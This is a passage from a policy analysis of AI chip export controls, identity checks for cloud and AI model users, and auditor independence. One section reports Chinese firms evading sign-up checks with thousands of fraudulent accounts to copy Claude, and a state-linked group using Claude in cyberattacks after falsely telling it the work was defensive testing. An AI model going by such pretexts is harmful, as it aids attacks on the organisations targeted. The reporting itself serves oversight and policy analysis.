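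### Where each check stopped short

The cases at TSMC, Super Micro and Megaspeed went wrong in different ways, and the evidence on the last two remains contested.

| Check | What it could have shown | Why it didn't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Name search | Nothing about Sophgo or Megaspeed, which were unlisted when they ordered | Governments list companies only after suspecting them |
| Buyer's history | Megaspeed dated from 2023 | So did many honest cloud companies, and BIS published this red flag only in 2025 |
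| The product | Sophgo wanted a large AI processor | Nothing yet required TSMC to presume that it was restricted |
| Power and space | Super Micro's buyer allegedly could not use what it ordered | An insider is among those accused of arranging the sales |
| Signed certificate | Only what the buyer chose to declare | Dishonest buyers sign too |
| Site visit | Fewer chips at Megaspeed's sites than it had imported | The count means little without import records, and came after delivery |

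Checks on the product, the power supply and the import records are the most promising, because each compares the buyer's account with something the buyer doesn't fully control. A certificate mostly repeats that account. Tracking a chip's location electronically would add another such check.

Site visits may not be enough to keep chips from barred buyers, because an inspection shows what is in a building on one day and the controls have to hold for years. Epoch cites a $120 million order large enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia, yet counts the order's 2,400 chips among those that smugglers handled.

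### Companies that a listed company half owns

The Entity List has traditionally restricted sales only to the companies it names. A legally separate subsidiary could buy what its listed parent could not, unless it was acting as a front. In September 2025 BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties, much as the Treasury's 50 percent rule does for sanctions.

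The new rule requires exporters to find out more than the Treasury's does. According to Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, an exporter that knows a listed party owns any share of a buyer must establish how large the share is. If it cannot, it needs a licence before it sells. Like the Treasury, BIS adds separate stakes together, and it does so across its own lists and certain sanctions lists.

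That gives exporters a reason to buy the ownership data that banks already use, though BIS acknowledged in the rule that accurate data is hard to get in some countries. An exporter that buys a database and still cannot establish the ownership share must apply for a licence or give up the sale.

The demand has outlasted the rule's brief period in force. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. In *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) at the law firm Skadden nevertheless advised clients to use the year to deal with "ownership visibility gaps". Kharon's explainer also warns that affiliates are not safe to deal with during the suspension, because selling to a front for a listed company was already illegal before the rule. Both firms are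 right on the law, but both also sell compliance help to worried exporters. Their advice shows what the market offered but doesn't show how much exporters bought.

The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it until 10 January 2027. As of early December, an exporter that stopped buying ownership data during the truce has about five weeks to decide whether to start again, and that decision depends more on trade negotiations than on the risk of diversion.

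Because the Affiliates Rule was paused, the Megaspeed listing covered only the seven companies BIS named in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, three of which have Megaspeed in their names. If the rule had been in force, the listing would also have covered any other company that those seven own at least half of, including companies set up later.

### A year of doubt about Chinese subsidiaries

A separate rule from November 2023 requires a licence to sell advanced AI chips to a company anywhere in the world if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Because the rule depends on location, it does not need a list of companies. For about a year, however, sellers could not be sure that it still applied.

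Doubt about whether the requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied began on 13 May 2025, the day of the diversion guidance. The Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of chip controls from the last days of the Biden administration, and would replace it. The Diffusion Rule had restated the requirement, and the department did not say whether the older version was still in force. On 31 May 2026, after questions from industry, BIS confirmed that it was, according to Baker McKenzie. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) then clarified that servers containing the chips were also covered.

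Critics read the confirmation as an admission of failed enforcement. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that wants tighter controls, argues in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that American firms may have sold an unknown number of chips to Chinese subsidiaries before then. The guidance lets buyers keep using chips they bought without a licence until further notice, and it places no new due-diligence duty on chip producers. Tom's Hardware cites a claim that hundreds of thousands of chips went to such buyers, but nobody has published sales records that would confirm it.

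Better checking would not have stopped these sales. The May 2025 guidance told sellers to find out where a buyer's ultimate parent was based. A careful seller could have done so, learned that it was in China, and been advised that the sale no longer needed a licence. Epoch's estimate would not include chips sold this way unless somebody later moved them into China.

### What the controls cost the buyer anyway

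Epoch's central estimate is that chips smuggled into China made up about 3 percent of global AI computing power and a third of China's at the end of 2025. Those shares imply that China had roughly 9 percent of the world total with the smuggled chips and 6 percent without them. Given its money and engineers, China would presumably have bought far more in an open market.

Most of that effect probably comes from sellers who obey the rule without having to investigate their buyers. A manufacturer that would otherwise ship to Beijing doesn't, because the shipment would be illegal and easy to trace. The alleged diversion is concentrated in two buyers, which is also consistent with most companies complying. But large cases are easier to find, and reporters have found dozens of small dealers in China.

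Due diligence matters mainly for buyers who hide, and having to hide makes chips more expensive for them. In one case on Epoch's list, about 2,000 H100s worth some $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million. Epoch suggests that resale prices can reach one and a half to two times the original. The Super Micro servers cost roughly $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, 660,000 H100-equivalents would have cost about $12 billion legally and perhaps $6 billion to $12 billion more on the black market. Nvidia says it supports only authorised products, so the buyer must also arrange its own repairs.

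Chinese buyers cannot easily turn to a domestic supplier. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even if Huawei had made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, they would have provided only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's output. The Council expected that share to fall to 4 percent in 2026.

Beijing caused part of the shortfall by discouraging imports of a weaker Nvidia chip that Washington had allowed. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, which the smuggling figures leave out. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS has restricted these rentals since November 2026.

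The controls can therefore work tolerably while the checks on hidden buyers work badly. Measuring the checks separately would require a test like the one Britain's financial regulator ran on screening software, in which the tester knows the right answer. In a 2009 test of export controls, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, set up a fictitious company and bought sensitive military and dual-use items from American suppliers. Officials could similarly place false orders for AI servers and record how many sellers asked about the power supply and how many shipped.

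## Whether identity checks stop barred users of cloud computing and AI models

A company that cannot buy restricted AI chips can rent them by the hour from a cloud provider, or pay for an account to use a model someone else trained. Either way, the supplier has to know who the customer is, but it often has little to go on beyond what the customer typed into a form. Sanctions law may also cover such accounts, since Britain's sanctions office counted access to Sabre's booking system as an economic resource.

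Penalty notices and indictments show only the failures that somebody noticed. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman avoided this problem by posing as customers. They sent similar requests to thousands of firms and varied how suspicious the customer looked.

### Buying a company without showing a passport

Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested formation agents, the firms that set up companies for clients. Criminals like shell companies, which have a legal identity but no staff or trade, because they can hide the real owner. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets international anti-money-laundering standards, expects governments to ensure that the authorities can identify that owner. Identifying owners depended in practice on the agents, because the researchers knew of only one official company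 register, Jersey's, that recorded them. If an agent never asked a client for a passport, the police could not later get a copy from the agent.

The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company confidentially, and nearly all of them asked which identity documents the agent would need. The researchers randomly assigned the versions of the email to agents. In the low-risk version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In another, the consultant came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and advised on government purchasing. In a third, the consultant came from Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.

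Of the agents who replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification (a certified copy of an official photo document), and 22 percent did not ask for any document. The table shows results as a percentage of emails sent for the international sample, in which nearly all the agents were outside the United States.

| Agent's response | Low-risk consultant | Corruption risk | Terrorism risk |
|---|---|---|---|
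| No reply | 45 | 54 | 58 |
| Refused | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Offered a company, wanted certified documents | 19 | 15 | 15 |
| Offered a company, wanted weaker proof | 16 | 14 | 11 |
| Offered a company, wanted nothing | 9 | 9 | 5 |

Agents replied less often to riskier customers but did not ask them more questions. The low-risk consultant and the one from a corrupt country each needed about 11 emails, on average, to find an agent who wanted no documents. The consultant with the terrorism profile needed 18 or 19.

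Most of the failures to reply had nothing to do with risk. When the researchers sent a bland follow-up to agents who had never replied, 91 percent of those outside the United States ignored that too. But because the researchers assigned the email versions at random, the terrorism profile itself must have caused the additional 13 percentage points of non-response. Some agents were screening customers by not writing back, which protects the agent but leaves the customer free to try another.

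Telling agents about the FATF rules made no difference, but falsely telling American agents that the tax authority enforced those rules cut the share offering a company without documents from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. Offering to pay extra for confidentiality lowered the share who asked for certified documents from 18.9 to 14.2 percent, but did not raise the share who offered a company without any documents.

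The researchers also found that rich countries did worse than tax havens. A customer would have needed to approach about 25 agents in tax havens to find one who wanted no documents, compared with about 8 in developed countries. Several countries that regulate their agents had near-perfect records. The United States did not license agents, and only 10 of the 1,722 in a separate American sample asked for certified documents. Many of the others were probably breaking an international standard but no law that bound them. Comparing these results with those from the tax havens shows how much supervision and enforcement can improve compliance.

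Sharman (2014) adds that the agents' behaviour had almost no connection with their countries' FATF ratings. A country could have a good rating while agents there sold untraceable companies to strangers.

### What banks asked

Banks should do better than formation agents, since they are among the most heavily supervised businesses in the world and pay large fines for money laundering. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested them in *Banking bad?* with a similar method, but this time with real companies. They incorporated a dozen in places with different reputations and sent more than 15,000 emails to about 5,000 banks asking for a corporate account.

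ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes how researchers emailed similar requests to 7,000 intermediaries that arrange accounts. They chose places to represent different risks: the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles for tax evasion, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh for corruption, and Pakistan for terrorist financing. They included Australia and New Zealand for comparison. They also varied the company's expected revenue, from $500,000 to $30 million.

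Banks treated high-risk customers only marginally differently from low-risk ones. They were more likely both to refuse and to ignore customers who posed a terrorism risk. Registration in a tax haven hardly changed whether banks replied, but it made them less likely to follow the identification rules, the opposite of what the rules are meant to achieve. About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not require them to identify the company's real owner, so any representative's papers would apparently have been enough.

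The banks also gave much the same answer to a company expecting $30 million a year as to one expecting $500,000. This fits poorly with the theory that banks weigh the profit from a customer against the risk of a fine. Findley and colleagues think habit may better explain the similar answers, because staff follow a standard procedure whoever is asking.

The study measured how banks responded to a first email, not whether they went on to open an account. It probably understates how much banks eventually find out, because a bank may ask harder questions later and an unsolicited email from a foreign company is an odd way to approach one. For many cloud and AI services, however, the first contact is nearly the whole process.

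Both experiments are relevant to any rule that requires companies to check riskier customers more closely. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), governments now expect "risk-based compliance and due diligence" from data centres in return for controlled equipment. Banks have had this duty for much longer, and when a customer worried them, they mostly ended the conversation.

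### Three attempts to make cloud providers look

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers. Each provider would have needed a written customer identification programme, which the National Law Review compares to the know-your-customer information that banks keep. Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and identified the people who ultimately owned the account. These duties would have extended to foreign resellers of American cloud services, according to a law firm's alert reproduced on Longterm Wiki. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

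The identification requirement has remained a proposal. The comment period closed in April 2024, President Biden left office without a final rule, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had asked for the reports on AI training.

The department took a different approach on 13 May 2025, when it issued a policy statement about chips used to train AI models for parties based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Selling chips to a cloud provider that does such training, or helping with the training, may require a licence if the seller or helper knows that the model is meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. So a company needs to know both where the customer has its headquarters and what the model will be used for. A customer working for an intelligence service won't disclose that, and the same model can write advertising copy and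 analyse satellite pictures. Most providers could not establish the model's intended use without a tip-off or a careless email.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 does not depend on the model's purpose. American export law covers goods, software and technology, and BIS has long treated rented computing power as a service outside it. The rule therefore places its licence requirement on the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), anyone who sells or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to or for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council and says the rule aims to prevent companies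 from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries.

### How the November rule would work in one data centre

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of a chip's speed. An H100 chip has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers.

The hypothetical Malaysian cloud company that ordered 4,000 H100s could rent up to about 19 percent of them, or about 760 chips, to Chinese-owned customers without the sale needing a licence. If eight customers with Chinese parent companies each used 100 chips, the total would be 800 and the sale would need a licence. If the provider traced only seven of the eight parents, it would count 700 chips and wrongly believe that the sale was within the limit.

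A provider can't tell from a customer's forms whether the customer is barred. A Singapore company with a Singaporean director and bank card may belong to a Shenzhen group through two holding companies. Whether it is barred depends on its ultimate parent, as it does for chip sales, so the provider needs the same ownership data as a chip seller.

Ownership data doesn't show whom a customer is working for. If a contractor with no Chinese owners rents 800 chips to train a model for a client in Beijing, the computing is for a Chinese company, but no company register records that. The provider can ask the contractor who the client is, require a promise in the contract not to work for barred users, or watch for signs such as a large transfer of data to China. Resellers make this harder because the provider may know the reseller but not the reseller's customers.

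Operators with several sites also have to work out which of them count as one. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies across "linked data centers", which share workloads and data as a unified whole. It suggests that such operators consider separating the computing that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest. The advice is sensible, and operators who follow it may end up with 700 chips for Chinese-owned customers in each unconnected building.

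The rule also requires a licence to ship the chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. Officials will therefore see the Malaysian order before the chips leave, whoever the customers are. For equipment already in place, they rely on the operator. An operator that was serving Chinese-owned companies above the limit before the rule came out must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

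That threat may work better than a fine, because a foreign cloud company can ignore an American court more easily than it can do without American chips. But it works only on operators that get caught, and it does little to deter one that doesn't want more chips. The rule is also new, and BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027.

An earlier rule, from January 2026, covers chips that BIS allows companies to sell to China. The Federal Register text requires the buyer to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. PolicyRisk reports that exporters must also verify the buyer's checks and give BIS lists of planned remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A US-based laboratory with no financial stake in the parties to the sale must test the chips before they are shipped. The rule therefore requires strict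 independence for hardware testing but leaves the first screening of users to a buyer in China, which may be reluctant to turn away a customer because the US government has listed it.

### What AI companies ask their users

Developers of AI models have set up their own identity checks, mostly without any law specifying how. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves before using some of its most advanced models through its API. A representative submits a government ID from a country OpenAI serves, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Persona, an American identity-check vendor, handles the process. In 2026 Anthropic, which also uses Persona, began asking some Claude users for a photo ID and a live selfie.

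The software checks an identity document for signs of forgery and compares its photograph with a selfie. A pass is decent evidence that a real person holds a genuine document, but it doesn't show who employs that person, who pays the bill or who will use the account. A barred businessman could therefore get access by asking his nephew to sign up.

Companies bar whole countries as well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their models in mainland China, and in July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from there. Microsoft said at the time that its own customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud, so whether a customer was blocked depended on which company provided the access.

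In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it does not serve. The US Treasury's sanctions rule is similar but applies at 50 percent or more, so a company split evenly between a French parent and a Chinese parent on the sanctions list would fall under the Treasury's rule but not Anthropic's. Enforcing either rule requires data on who owns a company, which a passport scan does not contain.

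For the models that are best at hacking or biology, developers require applicants to justify their access, whereas ordinary identity checks are used to find reasons to refuse a customer. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, companies apply for whole teams, and approved users meet fewer refusals on security work. Anthropic has reserved its Mythos models for approved organisations since the first appeared in April 2026. Both companies also make exceptions to their biology safeguards for researchers they have vetted.

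Approving a few hundred organisations is far easier than checking millions of users, because staff can telephone the applicant's employer. It also more closely resembles the practice of the best formation agents, who asked for proof before handing anything over. The weak point is then the people inside an approved organisation, any of whom could misuse the access or lose a password.

### Barred users who got accounts

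AI developers have published most of the evidence that barred users get access. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers from more than 16 million exchanges and train their own models on them. The companies used services that resell access, and one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic identified the companies from patterns of use, internet addresses and technical traces, so the accounts had passed whatever checks it made at sign-up.

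Anthropic cited the episode as an argument for tight chip controls, so it had a motive for publishing it, and outsiders can't check the attribution. The number of accounts is easier to believe, because a company gains little by exaggerating how many impostors it let in.

Requiring an identity document for every account would have helped mainly by making the monitoring work better. If a borrowed or forged identity costs $50 (an invented price), identities for all 24,000 accounts would cost $1.2 million, which an AI company could afford. It could save money by buying only 1,000, but then each account would have to carry 16,000 exchanges instead of about 670, and heavy users are easier to spot.

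Government agents have also gained access. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans had used Claude to win and keep remote jobs at American companies under false identities. In November 2025 it described a group it judged to be working for the Chinese state, which had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations after telling the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. OpenAI has also closed accounts it linked to China and North Korea.

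Like penalty notices, these reports cover only the cases that were caught. A developer that publishes nothing may have fewer barred users or may not have looked. Nobody has yet tested AI providers the way Findley and colleagues tested banks, although it would be cheap. A regulator could recruit people with different passports, employers and employers' owners, have each apply to every large provider, and count how many got through and how many were wrongly refused.

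Developers have mixed incentives to check identities. They can be fined under strict liability for serving a sanctioned person, and they lose business when a rival copies a model. But much of what they promise about checking who owns a customer is their own policy, with no penalty for failing to detect a barred customer, and every extra step at sign-up drives away some people who would have paid.

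### What the checks cost everyone else

Identity checks can make access harder or impossible for lawful users. People whose country is not on the list can't verify their identity, however harmless their work, and neither can people without a passport or driving licence. Independent security researchers and students find many software flaws, but they have no employer to vouch for them. If AI companies behave like the banks in the experiment, they will refuse a user from Pakistan with a reasonable purpose when a couple of questions would have cleared him.

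For people who pass the checks, the larger harm is the loss of privacy. A chatbot account may hold questions about illness, debt or a dispute with an employer, and verification links those to a legal name and a face. Even if a company promises to protect identity documents, a supplier with weak security can expose them, and users can't change their faces as easily as a stolen password. In 2024 journalists found that AU10TIX, an Israeli vendor that checked documents for companies such as Uber and TikTok, had left login details exposed online for more than a year. In 2025 the chat service Discord said that intruders had reached the identity photographs of about 70,000 users through an outside customer-service firm.

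Storing less identity data would help. An identity service could confirm a single fact, such as that the applicant is an adult or works for a hospital, without passing on the document. The digital wallets that EU countries are due to offer from the end of 2026 are designed to allow this. They would do little to verify ownership, which the November rule depends on.

When companies rely on the same vendor, its mistakes can affect a person's dealings with all of them, as the Finsbury Park Mosque found with its banks. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, so a person whom its software wrongly rejects may be shut out of two of the leading AI services at once, and a forgery that it accepts may give access to both. The user has no contract with the vendor and may not learn whether the vendor or the AI company made the decision.

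A vendor that serves many companies can also detect fraud that no single client could, such as the same face on thirty passports at thirty companies. To do this, it must store and compare the faces of people who have done nothing wrong, across companies they never expected to be connected. Clients may have good reasons to forbid this in their contracts. If they do, a failure at the vendor can still affect all of them, but they do not get the better detection.

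## Whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, as large frontier developers will in Illinois and the six signatories will under the White House accord. Supporters of private auditors think that an auditor's concern for its licence and reputation can keep its reports honest. Critics expect auditors to favour the clients who pay them, and supporters of public inspection would take the choice away from the company. Researchers have tested these claims quite directly, but in markets unrelated to AI.

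### The auditor's sum

An auditor who cares only about money will write a lenient report when

income gained by leniency > chance of exposure × loss if exposed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit firm earns $400,000 a year in profit from one developer and could keep the work for five more years, a total of $2 million. The firm finds a serious fault. Reporting it would raise the chance that the developer changes auditors from 10 to 60 percent, so the firm expects to gain $1 million by keeping quiet. If the fault later came to light, the firm would lose $8 million of other business, but it puts the chance of that at 5 percent, an expected loss of $400,000.

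| Arrangement | Gain from leniency | Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client picks the auditor, nobody re-checks | $1 million | 5% | $8 million | $0.4 million |
| The same, with many rival auditors to switch to | $1.6 million | 5% | $8 million | $0.4 million |
| Client picks, a second team re-checks one report in five | $1 million | 24% | $8 million | $1.9 million |
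| The same, but the auditor has little other business | $1 million | 24% | $1 million | $0.24 million |
| Somebody else assigns the auditor | None | 5% | $8 million | $0.4 million |

Honest reporting is more profitable for the auditor in the third and last rows. The example assumes that when the auditor has many rivals, an unfavorable report raises its chance of losing the client from 10 to 90 percent. Re-checks do little to deter dishonest reporting by a firm that has hardly any other business to lose, which may describe a new firm set up to audit AI developers.

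The Illinois and California laws forbid fees that depend on the audit's result. This barely changes the auditor's financial incentive to please the developer, because the developer still decides who gets next year's contract.

Few auditors are this calculating. Lenient reports more often come from auditors who resolve each doubt in the client's favour, and some psychologists argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If that were the whole problem, changing who pays the auditor would not help much.

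### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the factory and the state pollution board. On paper the scheme was stricter than the Illinois law. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a team for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

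Everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The board treated its review of the reports as a formality, and factory owners went to court to end the scheme, arguing that the board never followed up.

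Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year trial at 473 plants. They left about half under the old rules and made four changes for the others:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
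- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the rest 40,000 or 35,000, depending on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported about 85 percent of readings as within the legal limits, but the re-checks found only 56 percent. For smoke and dust, 73 percent of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the re-checks, so auditors were apparently writing down numbers that would pass without looking too good.

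Under the new rules, the gap between reported and actual compliance shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain this, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and those firms reported more honestly at plants where the researchers had placed them than at plants that had hired them. This is evidence against the idea that auditors are simply honest or dishonest, and it supports the case for keeping private auditors.

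Plants under the new rules also polluted less. Their pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings normally vary, in a survey about six months after the last audits. For organic waste in water, a fall of that size would take an average reading from 191 milligrams per litre to about 148, still above the legal limit of 30. The share of readings within the limits did not rise significantly.

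Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because an honest audit put them at much greater risk of punishment by the board. When its inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity more than 70 percent of the time. For plants just over the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time.

### Which of the four changes worked

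It is impossible to tell which change caused the improvement, because every plant in the reformed half got all of them. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would work alone. Paying auditors from a central pool would not stop a plant from picking a lenient one if it could still choose its auditor. A better-paid auditor whose work nobody re-checked could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee was too low could not afford to take the measurements.

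There is suggestive evidence about two of the parts. The pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began in the second. But pay for accuracy began everywhere at once, so another change at the same time could explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors whose work had recently been re-checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they now expected re-checks there too.

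The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors. In each year, roughly 30 percent of plants filed no audit, with no significant difference between plants under the old rules and those under the new. Auditing reform can't reach a company that ignores the requirement to be audited, though this matters less in Illinois, where officials have only a handful of covered developers to track.

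For AI, the biggest limitation is that some audit judgments can't be checked by repeating a measurement. Somebody can measure a factory's waste water again a fortnight later and expect a similar number, and some tests of AI models can be repeated in the same way. But if an auditor judges whether a developer's senior safety staff have real authority, a re-checker who disagreed could not prove the auditor wrong.

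### When customers shop for a pass

Car owners want their cars to pass emissions tests, and can go to another garage next year if they fail. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Bennett and colleagues argue that leniency is especially likely where the rules restrict competition on price, since garages can still attract customers by making the test easier to pass.

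Competitors were not placed at random, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the Gujarat trial. It fits the second row of the table, and it poses a difficulty for Hadfield and Clark's proposed market of private regulators, which depends on companies being able to switch. Their proposal relies on the government to spot regulators that compete by being lenient. But some garages were lenient even though they tested against an official limit with a machine that prints a number.

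Tightening the limit may not help as much as legislators hope. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied a state that made its emissions standard stricter. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed straight away. The test results also fell off sharply at the limit, much as Gujarat's audit readings did. A frontier developer that publishes stricter safety thresholds but keeps the auditor who approved the old ones could see a similarly sudden improvement in its audit results.

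Certification can also mislead because of who applies for it, even if no one bends a result. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Benjamin Edelman (not the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied employment law) checked more than 500,000 popular websites against safety ratings from SiteAdvisor. Of the sites that had bought a privacy seal from TRUSTe, 5.4 percent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest. He explains in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that a seal is worth most to sites that visitors would otherwise have reason to distrust, so those sites apply, and they get the seal if the certifier checks little. A rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, BBBOnline, seemed to have a little value.

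TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every site it certified had to change something first. Even if both claims are true, the seal may have attracted an unusually bad pool of applicants. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor rated how safe a site was, while TRUSTe certified how it handled personal data. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. According to Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo*, critics had long complained that TRUSTe charged up to $7,000 a year and checked only whether a company had a privacy policy, not whether the policy was good. In 2014 TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly re-checks it promised.

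California's voluntary verification of AI developers could attract the wrong applicants in the same way if one of the state's approved organisations is known to be lenient. A court would then hear that organisation's report as evidence that the developer had taken care.

### What reputation and training can do

The main argument for letting clients choose their auditors is that auditors have reputations to protect. In separate work, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors in Gujarat known for accuracy could charge more. They also expect reputation to work better in markets with only a few auditors, because each has more to lose. But auditors in Gujarat still reported nearly three in ten readings falsely, so the premium can't have been large enough to ensure accurate reporting.

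Client payments can influence large firms too. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of a company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake, even though the industry is concentrated and closely watched.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had even more to lose. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, well under 1 percent of its worldwide revenue, and approving Enron's accounts destroyed the firm. The fee was not worth that risk to Andersen as a whole, but the Houston partners who dealt with Enron every day made the decisions, and they stood to lose their biggest client. An AI developer may likewise be a minor client for a big audit firm, while the career of the person who runs its audit depends on keeping that client.

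Training seems to do less for auditors' honesty than for their skill. Each Gujarat audit team had to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two members needed a year's experience. Yet these qualified auditors reported false readings at one plant and true ones at another. Britain plans to begin by certifying individual AI assessors, which would help buyers avoid incompetent ones, but this evidence suggests it would do little to stop competent assessors from misreporting to keep a client.

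### The Delve reports

The case closest to AI concerns Delve, an American start-up that sells software for getting through security audits and raised $32 million in July 2025. Its clients included well-known AI companies. Most of its clients wanted a SOC 2 report, an accountant's check on security controls that AIUC also pairs with its certificate for AI agents. The law doesn't require these reports, but big customers often won't buy software without one.

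In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients received an email saying that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential reports was open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. In March 2026 an anonymous client published *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), an analysis of the leaked files. It counted 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same sentence about device scanning in 493 of them. Although this repetition got most of the attention, it is some of the weaker evidence, because companies that use the same software and adopt the same policies will describe their security in the same words.

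The auditors' conclusions are much harder to explain. In 259 of the reports, the accountant was supposed to have tested each control over several months. All 259 included the statement that a control on deleting customer data could not be tested because no customer had left. If each client had only a 5 percent chance of losing a customer in that period, the chance that none of the 259 did would be less than one in half a million. All 259 also had the same word missing from the sentence reporting that the client had had no security incident. Under a control about cyber insurance, the conclusion in every report was about something else. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its own systems.

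Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that the email was AI-generated and its claims false. He said human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, and that there was "no impact to the validity of your audit report". The company also said, in a published account of its process, that no two reports were the same. The leaked files contradict this, at least for the parts an auditor is supposed to write. They do not show what the accountants did before signing, and a firm that started from a template could in theory have tested everything and found no exceptions.

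deepdelver is not a neutral witness. By this account, the writer's company accepted ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and published a list of security measures it did not have. It kept quiet when customers relied on them, until some began to ask for proof. That gives the writer a reason to blame Delve. It also makes the story more believable in one respect, because few people invent a confession like that. The price should have been a warning. Delve came down from $15,000 to $6,000 and included a second certification and a 200-hour test by hired hackers, which works out at $30 an hour with the audits thrown in free. (The client says it got an automated scan instead.) Gujarat's cheap audits had the same explanation.

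The audit firms had an incentive to keep Delve's referrals, which a rule about clients and fees would not cover. According to deepdelver, more than 99 percent of Delve's recent clients went to one of two firms, Accorp and Gradient, which the writer calls mills that rubber-stamped what Delve sent them. If that is right, the firms' customer was in effect Delve. Failing one start-up would lose an auditor a small fee, but failing several might lose it hundreds of referrals. Neither firm would need a financial interest in the start-ups, so both could pass the usual test of independence.

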